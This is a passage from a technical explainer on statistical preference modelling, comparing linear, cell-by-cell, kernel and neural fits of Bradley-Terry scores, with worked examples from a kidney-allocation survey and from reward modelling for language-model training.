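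Which of these fits is best depends on the mix it will be used on. Over the 90:10 mix, the mean squared error of score differences is 0.37 for the fit with weight 0.66 and 1.21 for the fit with weight 0.24. Over an even mix, the errors are 1.52 and 1.02. An analyst who knows the intended mix can reweight the answers to match it. Counting each answer from the rare group nine times would move the weight from 0.66 to 0.24, but would also increase the variance.

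The usual standard error does not reveal the problem. In the 90:10 mix, the weight is 0.66, with a standard error of 0.04 for 1,000 answers and 0.004 for 100,000. Comparing the overall predicted and observed shares doesn't help either, because the fit matches the overall share by construction. The problem shows up only when the analyst checks the groups separately. Of 1,000 answers, about 100 come from the rare group. The fit predicts that 79 of these favour +1, but only around 40 will.

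### A test with artificial preferences

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data, with 16 options in each of 16 contexts. They used a small neural network to generate the true scores and trained a second network of the same design on simulated comparisons. In one version, the answers followed the Bradley-Terry model. In the other, the researchers added cycles to the preferences by raising the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each option in a cycle gained as many expected wins against one opponent as it lost against another, so the scores that best fit the data stayed the same, although they no longer gave the right probabilities.

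| Comparisons | Score error, model holds | Score error, model violated | Probability error, model holds | Probability error, model violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The score error is the root mean squared distance from the best-fitting scores, and the probability error is the mean absolute error in percentage points. With more data, both networks approached the same scores, but a gap remained between their probability errors, which was 3.3 points with 128 comparisons and 3.9 points with 131,072.

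The experiment confirms that the fit converges to the projection and that an error remains. It is a less direct test of a linear fit, because a richer score function can reproduce an interaction between two attributes, but no score function can reproduce a cycle. Both versions also used the same comparison distribution, so the experiment did not test whether a different choice of pairs changes the limit.

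### Rewards that are almost linear

How much harm the remaining error does depends on how far the true scores are from linear. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assume that some linear reward is within ε of the true reward for every prompt and response. They then bound the loss in expected true reward when a developer trains a language model on the fitted reward instead of the true one. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

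loss ≤ R + Λ√(p/n) + 2ε.

Here R is the loss due to the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one. Λ includes the constants and is larger when the comparisons cover some directions poorly. The second term shrinks as n grows, but 2ε does not. The 2ε arises because the loss compares two language models, the best one and the trained one, and replacing the true reward with the linear one changes the expected reward of any language model by at most ε.

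This argument has a gap because a misspecified fit converges to the projection, which can differ from the closest linear reward. The proof takes the bound for a correctly specified model and applies it to the distance between the fitted reward and the closest linear reward. In the two-attribute example, the closest linear function has a weight of 0.3 and is off by at most 0.5 whatever pairs respondents compare, but the fitted weight can be 0.66, 0.24 or −0.11 depending on the pairs.

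As a result, the lasting loss can be larger than 2ε. Suppose only 10% of the comparisons have the second attribute at +1, so the weight is −0.11. Whenever that attribute is +1, the fit picks the worse option and loses 1.6 points, while 2ε is 1. If the attribute is +1 in more than 63% of later choices, the average loss exceeds 1. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but rescaling the rewards would not remove the problem. So 2ε is a reasonable guide only if the comparisons resemble the choices that the scores will later inform.

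Pukdee and colleagues give a bound that uses the projection. The squared error on the pairs of interest is at most a constant times the sum of three terms: the projection's own squared error on those pairs, a term that shrinks with the sample size, and a term for misspecification. The last two also grow when the collected comparisons cover the pairs of interest poorly. The misspecification term is unnecessary for a linear fit, because the equation for β* makes the quantity it bounds zero. With unlimited data, only the projection's error then remains.

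Nika and colleagues also argue that DPO, which skips the reward model, can avoid the lasting loss. Their bound for DPO replaces 2ε with a multiple of βD whenever that is smaller, where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model and D is the divergence between the ideal penalised model and its closest approximation in the class of language models being trained. If β shrinks like 1/√n and D stays bounded, this term goes to zero as the sample size n grows.

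D probably does not stay bounded. As the penalty shrinks, the ideal model puts nearly all its probability on the best response to each prompt. If the model class cannot approximate this, D grows like 1/β and βD does not shrink. Shi and colleagues extend the comparison between the two methods to misspecified nonlinear classes, measuring performance by the penalised objective that both methods were designed to optimise.

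### Less variance around the same limit

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction for misspecified reward models. The correction makes the fit more precise but does not change what it converges to as the amount of data grows.

Misspecification adds a source of variance that a correct model does not have. Close to β*, the error of the fit is approximately

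β̂ − β* ≈ J*⁻¹ · (1/n) Σ (y − P*) d,

where J* is the information matrix computed with P* in place of P. The term y − P* is the sum of y − P, the randomness of the answer, and P − P*, the error of the model on that pair. In a correct model, the second part is always zero. In a misspecified model it is zero only on average, so the estimate also depends on which pairs happened to enter the sample. If a sample from the 90:10 mix contains 12% rare pairs by chance, the fitted weight comes out too low.

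To remove this second source, Ye and colleagues first train a richer auxiliary model to predict the answers. They then fit the simple model with a loss that has three parts:

- the ordinary log-loss on the recorded answers;
- minus the log-loss that the auxiliary model leads one to expect on the same pairs;
- plus the log-loss that it leads one to expect on new pairs of responses to the same prompts.

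The new pairs need no human answers, so a developer can generate as many as they like. If the new pairs come from the same language model as the recorded pairs, the second and third parts cancel out on average, and the limit is still β*. In any particular sample, these two parts correct for an unrepresentative draw of responses. Ye and colleagues prove that when the auxiliary model is accurate, this correction cannot raise the leading part of the variance and usually lowers it if the simple model is wrong. The correction brings no improvement if the simple model is right.

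In the 90:10 example, the choice of pairs accounts for 10% of the variance of the fitted weight. Removing that variance would reduce the standard error by 5% and leave the weight at 0.66. Similarly, in Ye and colleagues' theorem on the trained language model, the expected loss is the loss at β* plus a term proportional to the variance, and the correction does not change the loss at β*.

The gains in their experiments were still large. On a public dataset of dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, a GPT judge preferred the corrected method's responses to those of standard DPO about 80% of the time. It preferred them to those of the strongest of nine alternatives 53% to 64% of the time, depending on how randomly the models sampled their responses. The corrected method used a different loss function from standard DPO, but it also won 81% to 84% of the time against an uncorrected version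 with the same loss, so the loss function doesn't explain the gain. Either variance was a large part of the error in these models, or the correction helps in ways that the theorem doesn't cover. The improvement was smaller on a task of summarising Reddit posts, where the recorded responses came from a somewhat different model than the one assumed.

An accurate auxiliary model could also replace the simple one. Ye and colleagues keep the simple model because more general preference models can require more computation and slow down the language model's training.

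### Whether a wrong fit still orders most pairs

Many users of preference scores only need to know which of two options is better. For them, a biased fit may be good enough. An estimated score difference has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true difference, as Pukdee and colleagues note, so moderate errors can only reverse close pairs. It follows that for any threshold k, the share of wrongly ordered pairs is at most

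share of pairs with a true difference below k + (mean squared error) / k².

If the mean squared error is 0.01 and 5% of pairs differ by less than 0.5 points, a linear fit gets at most 5% + 4% = 9% of the pairs wrong.

The defence also holds, however large the error, when respondents only compare options that differ in one attribute. The fitted probability for that attribute is then an average of the true ones, so the weight must lie between the smallest and largest true effects. If the attribute affects preferences in the same direction in every group, the fit gets that direction right, whatever the mix of comparisons. The kidney survey, where the two fits agreed on the ranking, resembles this case because each drawback lowers a patient's score in every group.

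The argument does not extend to trade-offs. Suppose one attribute is worth 1.6 points in one group and 0.4 in another, while a second attribute is worth 1 point in both. The first attribute should outweigh the second only in the first group, but a linear fit ranks them the same way in both. It is therefore wrong in one group, even though every effect has a constant direction.

A linear fit can order most pairs correctly and still concentrate its mistakes in one group. In the 90:10 example, it orders 90% of the comparisons correctly, and the 10% it gets wrong are all the comparisons in the rare group. This would barely change a benchmark score. Tested on single recorded answers, the true score function is right 80.9% of the time and the linear fit 78.9%. In a survey about medical priorities, that two-point difference could mean that the fit always reverses the rankings of a minority of patients.

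High accuracy on the collected comparisons is also weak evidence of accuracy on other mixes of options. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on responses rated for truthfulness and instruction following. They generated the preferences from a fixed weighted sum of the two ratings, which the models could not see. They varied how strongly the ratings were correlated in the training data, then tested the models on new responses where the correlation was either the same or negative.

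| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data hardly depended on the correlation, but accuracy on the changed mix fell by almost seven points. The full dataset, which developers widely use, has a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the decline to a shortage of responses that are good in one respect and bad in the other. More data could in principle correct that shortage, so the experiment doesn't isolate the permanent error of a misspecified fit. It does show that two models can order familiar pairs about equally well and still differ considerably in how well they order new ones.

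That matters most for reward models, because training a language model on the scores changes its responses. A fit that was accurate for the original mix of responses is then used to score a different mix.

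## One score per cell, and when it overtakes the linear fit

A cell-by-cell fit has no approximation bias if all options in a cell have the same score and some score function describes the preferences. It has more parameters than a linear fit, and therefore more variance. It becomes more accurate than the linear fit once there are enough comparisons that this extra variance no longer outweighs the linear fit's approximation bias.

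### The same regression with more features

A cell's indicator is a feature equal to 1 for options in that cell and 0 for all others. A weighted sum of these indicators can take any value in each cell, so a linear fit on them is the cell-by-cell fit. Li and Xu therefore treat this fit as a special case of their linear model.

The risk formula for a linear fit therefore applies, with the K − 1 free scores in place of the p weights. When the answers are close to even,

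risk ≈ 4(K − 1)/n.

If respondents compare all pairs of cells equally often, this is the expected squared error for every pair. Otherwise, it is only the average over the comparisons, and the error on a particular pair depends on how the comparisons link the cells. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses this dependence in detail.

With eight cells there are 28 pairs, so each pair receives n/28 answers. Estimating the score difference between two cells from those answers alone would give a variance of 112/n. The fit reduces this to 28/n because it also uses comparisons of the two cells with the other six.

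### The crossover sample size

A linear fit is a cell-by-cell fit with restrictions. Requiring the penalty for old age to be the same in every cell, for instance, ties the scores of the old patients to those of the young ones. There are K − 1 − p such restrictions, and each one saves 4/n of variance. Write b² for the squared approximation bias of the linear fit. For near-even answers, the two risks are

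linear fit: 4p/n + b²

cell-by-cell fit: 4(K − 1)/n.

They are equal when n reaches the crossover sample size,

n* = 4(K − 1 − p) / b².

The linear fit has lower risk below n*, and the cell-by-cell fit has lower risk above it. Halving the typical bias of the linear fit quadruples n*. If the linear fit has no bias, there is no crossover, because the extra scores in the cell-by-cell fit only add variance.

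### Three attributes and one interaction

Three two-valued attributes, coded +1 and −1, make eight cells. The linear fit has three weights, and the cell-by-cell fit has seven free scores. Suppose the true score is a weighted sum of the attributes plus one interaction, g times the product of the first two. Changing the first attribute from −1 to +1 then raises the score by 4g more when the second attribute is +1 than when it is −1.

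If respondents compare all 28 pairs equally often and their answers are nearly even, the linear fit recovers the three weights correctly and misses the interaction entirely. The product is +1 in four cells and −1 in the other four. It differs in 4 × 4 = 16 of the 28 pairs, and on each of these the linear fit is off by 2g. The squared bias is therefore

b² = (16/28) × (2g)² = 16g²/7,

and the crossover is 4(7 − 3)/b² = 7/g² comparisons. That is 112 comparisons for g = 0.25 and 700 for g = 0.1.

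| Comparisons | Cell-by-cell risk | Linear risk, g = 0.25 | Linear risk, g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 112 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 700 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.145 | 0.025 |

At 112 comparisons, each pair has only four answers and both fits are typically off by half a point. So when the interaction is large, the fit with one score per cell overtakes the linear fit long before either is accurate. With g = 0.1, the typical error at the crossover is 0.2 points.

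When there are several interactions, including the three-way product of all the attributes, the sum of their squared sizes replaces g². Four interactions of 0.1 each give a crossover of 7/0.04 = 175 comparisons. The cell-by-cell fit may therefore be better even if every interaction looks negligible when checked separately.

### The kidney-allocation survey

The survey by Freedman and colleagues has the same structure. Its three attributes came from an earlier survey in which 100 people listed what a kidney policy should consider. Age was mentioned 80 times, health-related behaviour 53 times and general health 44 times. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its count. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 mentions, and the researchers left it out.

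In the main survey, half of the 289 respondents saw the two patients in reversed positions, to balance any effect of screen order. Across the 8,092 answers, each profile won this share of its comparisons:

| Patient | Chosen |
|---|---|
| 30, rare drinking, healthy | 94.0% |
| 30, rare drinking, cancer | 76.8% |
| 30, frequent drinking, healthy | 63.2% |
| 70, rare drinking, healthy | 56.1% |
| 30, frequent drinking, cancer | 43.5% |
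| 70, rare drinking, cancer | 36.3% |
| 70, frequent drinking, healthy | 23.6% |
| 70, frequent drinking, cancer | 6.4% |

Freedman and colleagues' attribute-based fit included a random deviation for each profile, so that comparisons involving the same profile could share an error. The published attribute-based scores are exactly additive, so they include only the weighted sum, without these deviations.

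The direct scores, from the cell-by-cell fit, differ from these mainly in a three-way interaction. In the direct scores, cancer lowers the score of a young light drinker by 1.44 points and that of an old heavy drinker by 1.41, but it lowers the scores of the two groups in between by only 1.06 and 1.07. In the coding above, the three-way interaction is about 0.09 and the two-way interactions are at most 0.02. This is probably because respondents weigh the attributes differently. The top patient is at least as good as every other patient on every attribute, so people with different weights still agree, and their near-unanimous answers widen the gaps between scores at the top of the scale. The same happens at the bottom. In the middle, most pairs involve a trade-off, and disagreement moves the answers closer to an even split.

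The choice of fit hardly mattered for Freedman and colleagues' purpose. They ran 20 simulations of a kidney exchange over five years, using the direct scores to break ties. The exchange matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one. The earlier comparison with evenly spaced weights showed that this effect came from the order of the profiles and depended little on the exact scores, and both fits give the same order.

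### When answers are far from even

The formula 7/g² does not carry over directly to this survey, because many of its answers were nearly unanimous. According to the direct scores, respondents prefer the top patient to the runner-up with a probability of 81%, and to the bottom patient with a probability of 99.7%. Computing the information matrix from the fitted scores gives these variances:

| | Near-even answers | Kidney survey |
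|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, 3 weights | 12/n | 36/n |
| Cell-by-cell fit, 7 free scores | 28/n | 77/n |
| Difference | 16/n | 41/n |

For the same squared bias, the crossover comes about two and a half times later than with near-even answers.

The two published sets of scores give an estimate of the bias. Over the 28 pairs, the mean squared gap between them is 0.020. If the linear model were correct and all answers were independent, sampling noise alone would produce a mean squared gap of about 41/8,092 = 0.005. Subtracting this leaves a squared bias of 0.015, which implies that the cell-by-cell fit overtakes the linear fit at roughly 2,700 answers. On these figures, the survey is large enough for the cell-by-cell fit to do better, with a typical error of 0.10 points against 0.14 for the linear fit. But the answers were not independent. If dependence made the noise four times as large, the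 noise would account for the whole gap, and the linear model could still be correct.

In small samples, lopsided answers can make an estimated score infinite, which is a worse problem than a larger constant. Suppose a survey of the same population collected only 112 answers, four for each pair. Going by the direct scores, the top patient would win all 28 of its comparisons 16% of the time, and the bottom patient would lose all of its 28 15% of the time. In about 29% of such surveys, at least one of the two would have an infinite estimated score. The variance formula assumes that estimates scatter symmetrically around the truth, so it does not apply to these surveys.

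Lopsidedness matters less for forecasting answers, because the variance part of excess log-loss stays at about (K − 1)/(2n) for the cell-by-cell fit and p/(2n) for the linear fit. If L is the excess log-loss that the linear fit would keep with unlimited data, the cell-by-cell fit overtakes it at about n = (K − 1 − p)/(2L), or 2/L for eight cells. An interaction that affects only near-unanimous pairs barely changes L, so the linear fit can still forecast better long after it becomes worse at estimating scores.

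### Many answers from the same people

Twenty-eight answers from one person give less information about a population than 28 answers from different people. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants the same kidney-allocation questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial questions, participants departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. On one question, the 52 participants in the second study split 53% to 47%, yet the average participant gave their usual answer 86% of the time.

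Suppose the population is evenly split on such a question and everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time. Two answers from the same person then have a correlation of 0.53, so twenty answers from one person provide about as much information about the population's split as one answer each from 1.8 people.

Answers to different questions about the same options are also correlated, because someone who is unusually lenient towards drinkers will favour them in every pair. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) reviews models that represent this correlation with random effects, and notes that they are more realistic but harder to fit numerically. In *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), each person's score for an option is the common score plus a personal deviation.

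A simple case shows the size of the effect. Let N people each judge all pairs of K cells once, with near-even answers and independent personal deviations of variance τ². The variance of an estimated score difference is then about

8/(KN) + 2τ²/N.

The first term is the usual 4(K − 1)/n, written in terms of people. The second comes from sampling particular people, and asking them more questions does not reduce it. With eight cells and a standard deviation τ of half a point, the variance is 50% higher than the usual formula gives, so 8,092 answers are only as precise as about 5,400 independent ones. With 81 cells, the variance is about six times what the formula gives.

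The effect on the crossover depends on how people differ. If their deviations are unrelated from cell to cell, as in this example, each extra score adds 50% more variance, and the crossover for g = 0.1 rises from 700 to 1,050 answers. If people differ only in the weights they give to the attributes, both fits have the same additional variance and the crossover does not change. In either case, the standard errors from ordinary software are too small. Resampling whole respondents instead of single answers gives more accurate ones.

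### More attributes and thinner cells

Because each additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of cells, the crossover rises quickly. With a single interaction of 0.25, all pairs compared equally often and near-even answers, it grows as follows:

| Two-valued attributes | Cells | Free scores | Crossover, in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 112 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 806 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 32,400 |
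| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 33.6 million |

In the larger cases, the cell-by-cell fit overtakes the linear fit when each cell has appeared in about 64 comparisons. Real surveys with many attributes tend to have more than one interaction, which would lower that number. Even so, the cell-by-cell fit would have a typical error of 0.7 points in a survey of 8,092 answers on ten attributes.

The number of cells grows even faster when attributes have more than two values. The first study by Boerstler and colleagues used four attributes with three values each, which makes 81 cells and 6,561 ordered pairs. The second used five attributes with four to six values each, and the researchers counted 5.76 million ordered pairs, which implies 2,400 cells. Each participant gave at most 600 answers. For one participant in the first study, a linear fit with four weights would have a lower risk than 81 separate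 scores unless its typical bias exceeded 0.7 points, even if the answers were split almost equally. In the second study, 600 answers could cover at most half the cells.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, used these data to fit separate models to each participant. They did not try one score per cell, but they compared logistic regression with several methods that can follow interactions. They also simulated decision-makers who used rules of thumb, such as giving a point to any patient with dependents, and generated 1,000 answers from each. The figures are shares of held-out answers predicted correctly:

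| Method | First study | Second study | Simulated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85% | 82% | 79% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The linear method predicted real people's answers more accurately than all three flexible methods, even though at least one participant's preferences were not linear. For that participant, the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents, and having one dependent instead of none counted for much more than having two instead of one. Logistic regression missed both patterns but still predicted 76% of the participant's answers, against 70% for a decision tree. With a few hundred answers per person, the variance of the flexible methods apparently caused more error than the bias of the linear one. The simulated decision-makers' preferences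 were further from linear, and the random forest predicted their answers slightly more accurately than the linear method did. These figures measure only whether each prediction was right, so they are weak evidence about errors in the size of score differences.

Average risk also doesn't show what happens in the cells with the fewest answers. A cell that never appears in a comparison gets no estimated score, whereas a linear fit scores it from its features. With twenty attributes, 8,092 answers would leave at least 98% of the cells without a score. A cell can also have many answers and still not be connected to the rest by comparisons. Li and Xu describe four options with two attributes, where respondents compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. A linear fit can recover both attribute weights from these two pairs because the options share the weights, but a cell-by-cell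 fit can't determine the difference in score between one pair and the other.

A cell with few answers is also more likely to win or lose all its comparisons. If a cell appears in five near-even comparisons, this happens with probability 1/16, so among 1,024 such cells about 64 would have an infinite score. The scores of the other cells can still be finite. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this case quasi-complete separation, meaning that at the limit of the likelihood, some fitted probabilities equal 1 while others lie strictly between 0 and 1.

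Yan, Xu and Yang (2011), in *Grouped Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model*, simulated this for about 100 options. They divided the options into groups, and each option met every other option in its own group and the neighbouring groups once. With more groups, each option therefore had fewer comparisons. The table gives the share of simulations without a finite estimate for every option:

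| Comparisons per option, at most about | All scores equal | Scores spread over 2.3 points | Scores spread over 4.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| 30 | 0% | 5% | 88% |
| 13 | 13% | 89% | 100% |

The kidney scores span 5.9 points, more than in any of these simulations. That survey avoided the problem because each of its eight profiles appeared in about 2,000 comparisons. With 1,024 profiles, the same number of answers would give each profile only 16 comparisons.

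## Smooth and neural estimators for continuous features

With continuous features such as income or response length, the analyst must choose the width of the bins that serve as cells. Wide bins group options that people value differently, while narrow bins leave few answers for estimating each score.

### Choosing the bin width

Suppose each of d features runs from 0 to 1, and the analyst cuts each range into bins of width h, which makes 1/hᵈ cells. If respondents compare all the cells equally often and their answers split nearly evenly, the variance of the cell-by-cell fit is about 4/(nhᵈ).

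The fit now has an approximation bias, because it gives the same score to every option in a cell even if their true scores differ. How much they differ depends on the smoothness of the true score function. For β between 0 and 1, a function has smoothness β if the scores of two options at distance t differ by at most a constant times t^β. With β = 1 the slope is bounded, and smaller values allow steeper changes over short distances. Scores within a cell then vary by at most a multiple of h^β, so the squared bias is at most c·h^(2β), where c depends on how steep the function is. Together,

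risk ≈ c·h^(2β) + 4/(nhᵈ).

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

h^(2β+d) = 2d/(βcn).

The best width therefore shrinks like n^(−1/(2β+d)). At that width, both parts of the risk shrink like n^(−2β/(2β+d)), and the squared bias is d/(2β) times the variance.

For a concrete case, let the score change by about one point across the range of each feature, with options spread evenly. Each feature then adds h²/12 to the variance of the scores within a cell. A score difference involves two options, so the squared bias is dh²/6. These are the sample sizes needed for a typical error of 0.1 points:

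| Features | Bins per feature | Cells | Comparisons, binned fit | Comparisons, correct linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 4,200 | 400 |
| 2 | 8 | 67 | 53,000 | 800 |
| 5 | 11 | 147,000 | 206 million | 2,000 |
| 10 | 14 | 320 billion | 770 trillion | 4,000 |

The figures for the binned fit are also roughly the sample sizes at which it becomes more accurate than a linear fit with a typical bias of 0.1, because the linear fit has little variance at those sizes. An ordinary survey can reach the size needed for one or two features, but hardly any survey can reach the size needed for five.

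Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. When β = 1, halving the bin width halves the bias but multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵈ. To halve the risk, an analyst needs 2.8 times as many comparisons when there is one feature and 64 times as many when there are ten.

Many score functions are smoother than β = 1. With β = 2, for example, the slope changes gradually. Binning doesn't benefit from this because it assigns a constant score to each cell, which ignores the slope that even a very smooth function has there. Estimators that follow slopes and curves can achieve the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) for larger β too. With ten features and β = 2, halving their risk takes about 11 times as much data, instead of 64 times. Stone proved in 1982 that no estimator can improve on this rate for all functions of smoothness β.

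### Kernels and Gaussian processes

A kernel estimator has no boundaries between cells. The analyst chooses a function k(x, x′), called the kernel, that measures how similar two options are. The estimate is the score function s that maximises

ℓ(s) − (λ/2)‖s‖²,

where ℓ(s) is the log-likelihood and the norm ‖s‖ is large for functions that change quickly. The penalty λ does the job of the bin width. A larger λ gives a smoother estimate with more bias and less variance.

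Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, use a version for comparisons. It measures the similarity between two comparisons, A against B and C against D, as

k(A, C) + k(B, D) − k(A, D) − k(B, C).

The estimated score difference for a new pair is a weighted sum of that pair's similarities to the n recorded comparisons, so there are n weights to compute, however many features there are. If k(x, x′) is the dot product of the two feature vectors, the similarity is the dot product of the two feature differences, and the estimate is a linear fit with a penalty on large feature coefficients.

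A Gaussian process treats the unknown scores as jointly normal, with k as their covariance. With a matching λ, the kernel estimate is the most probable score function given the answers. The process also gives each pair a standard error, which is large for pairs unlike any that respondents have compared.

A kernel fit has no fixed number of parameters, so its variance depends on an effective number of parameters. Kayal and colleagues measure this with the maximum information gain, Γ(n), which is the most information that n comparisons can provide about the score function. For a linear kernel, Γ(n) grows like d·log n. For the squared-exponential kernel, which assumes extremely smooth functions, it grows like a power of log n. For Matérn kernels, which have an adjustable smoothness ν, it grows like n^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithmic factors. The best number of bins grows at the same rate, with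 β in place of ν, so a kernel with moderate smoothness still suffers from the curse of dimensionality. The squared-exponential kernel avoids much of it through its stronger smoothness assumption.

Under the noise assumed by the Bradley-Terry model, choices between options with similar scores are almost as informative as numeric ratings. A choice is only a single bit, but noise hides most of the extra detail in a rating. Suppose each rating is the option's score plus the model's Gumbel deviation, and respondents choose whichever option they would rate higher. The difference between two ratings then has a variance of π²/3, so averaging n such differences estimates the score difference with a variance of 3.3/n. Estimating it from n choices gives a variance of 4/n when the options are evenly matched, only about a fifth larger than with ratings. When the scores are 4 points apart, the variance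 from choices is 57/n, which is 17 times as large as with ratings.

Kayal and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that finds the best option in rounds. Within each round, it repeatedly compares the pair with the largest standard error. At the end of the round, it discards every option that is very unlikely to be the best, so later comparisons are between close rivals. Their analysis involves the largest value of 1/(P(1 − P)), which exceeds 22,000 if scores range from −5 to 5, but after the first round they can replace it with 6.

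With a Matérn kernel, about (1/ε)^(2+d/ν) comparisons are then enough to find an option that loses to the best one with probability at most ½ + ε. This matches, up to logarithmic factors, a known lower bound on the number of numeric ratings needed for a similar task. The pair kernel does not slow the rate, because its eigenvalues are exactly twice those of the original kernel, so Γ(n) grows equally fast.

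Kayal and colleagues call the match informal because the lower bound assumes normally distributed noise, while the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to Gumbel noise. The result also gives only the order of magnitude, so constants can differ. It depends on choosing each round's questions based on earlier answers, so a fixed survey with many lopsided pairs would not get the same benefit. In their experiments, the algorithm had lower average regret than an earlier method on every test function. It also did better on restaurant reviews, where it searched 275 restaurants with 32 features each.

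Feedback on long sequences of actions is harder to use than feedback on single choices. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) studies a learner that tries two strategies and receives one answer about which full sequence of actions was better. It proves that average regret goes to zero for all Matérn kernels, but the guaranteed rate can be very slow. With ten-dimensional inputs and ν = 2.5, the bound on average regret falls like n^(−1/30), so halving it takes about a billion times as many comparisons. The corresponding bound for single choices falls like n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many.

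### Neural reward estimators

Most reward models are neural networks. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, analyse a network that scores responses to a prompt, with the true reward a function of smoothness β in d input dimensions. They fit it by maximum likelihood and split its excess log-loss into two parts:

excess log-loss ≤ 2 × stochastic error + approximation error.

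The stochastic error is the largest gap, over all networks of the chosen size, between the average log-likelihood in the sample and its expected value. It grows with the size of the network and shrinks with n. The approximation error is the excess log-loss of the best network of that size, and it shrinks as the network grows. Like the bin width, the size of the network has a best value. Luo and colleagues keep the width fixed and let the depth grow like n^(d/(2d+4β)), up to a logarithm, which makes both errors shrink at the same rate. The mean squared error is then at most of order

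n^(−β/(d+2β)),

leaving out logarithms. They also assume that the comparisons link all the responses well enough, since a small log-loss does not otherwise guarantee accurate scores.

The exponent is half that of the best possible rate, which makes a large difference. With d = 10 and β = 2:

| | Rate | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct linear fit | n^(−1) | 2 times | 10 times |
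| Standard regression rate | n^(−2/7) | 11 times | 3,200 times |
| Bound by Luo and colleagues | n^(−1/7) | 128 times | 10 million times |

The last row is an upper bound, so the network's actual error may fall much faster. Two steps of the proof make the bound loose. First, it bounds the stochastic error by the worst case over all networks in the class, including those far from the truth. For a correct linear model with p = 20 weights and n = 8,000 answers, this kind of argument gives an excess log-loss of around √(p/n) = 0.05, while the actual value is about p/(2n) = 0.00125. Second, the proof treats the approximation error as proportional to the distance between the network and the true reward, but for small distances the excess log-loss is proportional to the squared distance. Tightening both steps would square both terms and give the standard rate.

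Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, prove the standard rate for a similar neural fit. In their model, each object has its own fixed score plus a smooth function of features that change from one comparison to the next. Their example is a tennis player whose strength peaks at 25. A linear effect of age could not represent this, because it would make players steadily stronger or steadily weaker as they got older. With m objects, the mean squared error of the estimated function is at most of order

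n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + m/n,

up to logarithms, which matches Stone's lower bound for the smooth part. Fang and colleagues point out that a reward model is the same model with the fixed scores set to zero. The second term, which is the cost of estimating those scores, should then disappear.

A bound with the right rate may still be too large to be useful as a number. With d = 10, β = 2 and 16,384 comparisons, the known factors in the 2025 bound multiply to more than two million, and that product must still be multiplied by an unspecified constant. The theorem also requires a network over a million units wide and about 48,000 layers deep. These sizes should not be taken literally, but the theorem is useful for showing how the error scales.

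### When clear preferences reduce regret

If a reward model is used only to pick the best response, its scores can have large errors without harm when that response is far ahead. Luo and colleagues express this as a margin condition. The share of prompts on which the best response beats an alternative with probability below ½ + t must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), where α lies between 0 and 1 and higher values mean fewer close comparisons. For example, if the best response's chance of winning is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across prompts, α is ½.

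Under this condition, they prove that

regret ≤ constant × (squared error)^(1/(3−2α)),

where the squared error is summed over the responses to a prompt and averaged over prompts. The proof is easiest to follow with two responses. Pick a threshold η. If the better response leads by less than η, choosing the wrong one costs less than η, and the margin condition makes such prompts rare. If it leads by more, a wrong choice requires a total error of at least η, and the share of prompts with such an error is at most a constant times the squared error divided by η². Choosing η to balance the two costs gives the exponent.

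Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 gives a regret of 0.1 when α = 0 and 0.03 when α = ½. As α approaches 1, the regret approaches 0.001.

For weak margins, a simpler argument gives a better rate. The regret from choosing the wrong response is at most the sum of the errors in two scores, so it can't exceed √2 times the square root of the squared error. This bound needs no margin condition and equals 0.045 in the example. The theorem therefore gives a faster rate only when α is above ½. At α = ½, with ten dimensions and β = 2, halving the regret requires 16,384 times as much data under the neural bound, compared with 128 times at the standard rate.

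The margin result applies to any estimator, including a linear fit. Clear preferences help both biased and noisy fits, so they are not by themselves a reason to choose a neural network.

### How large the network should be

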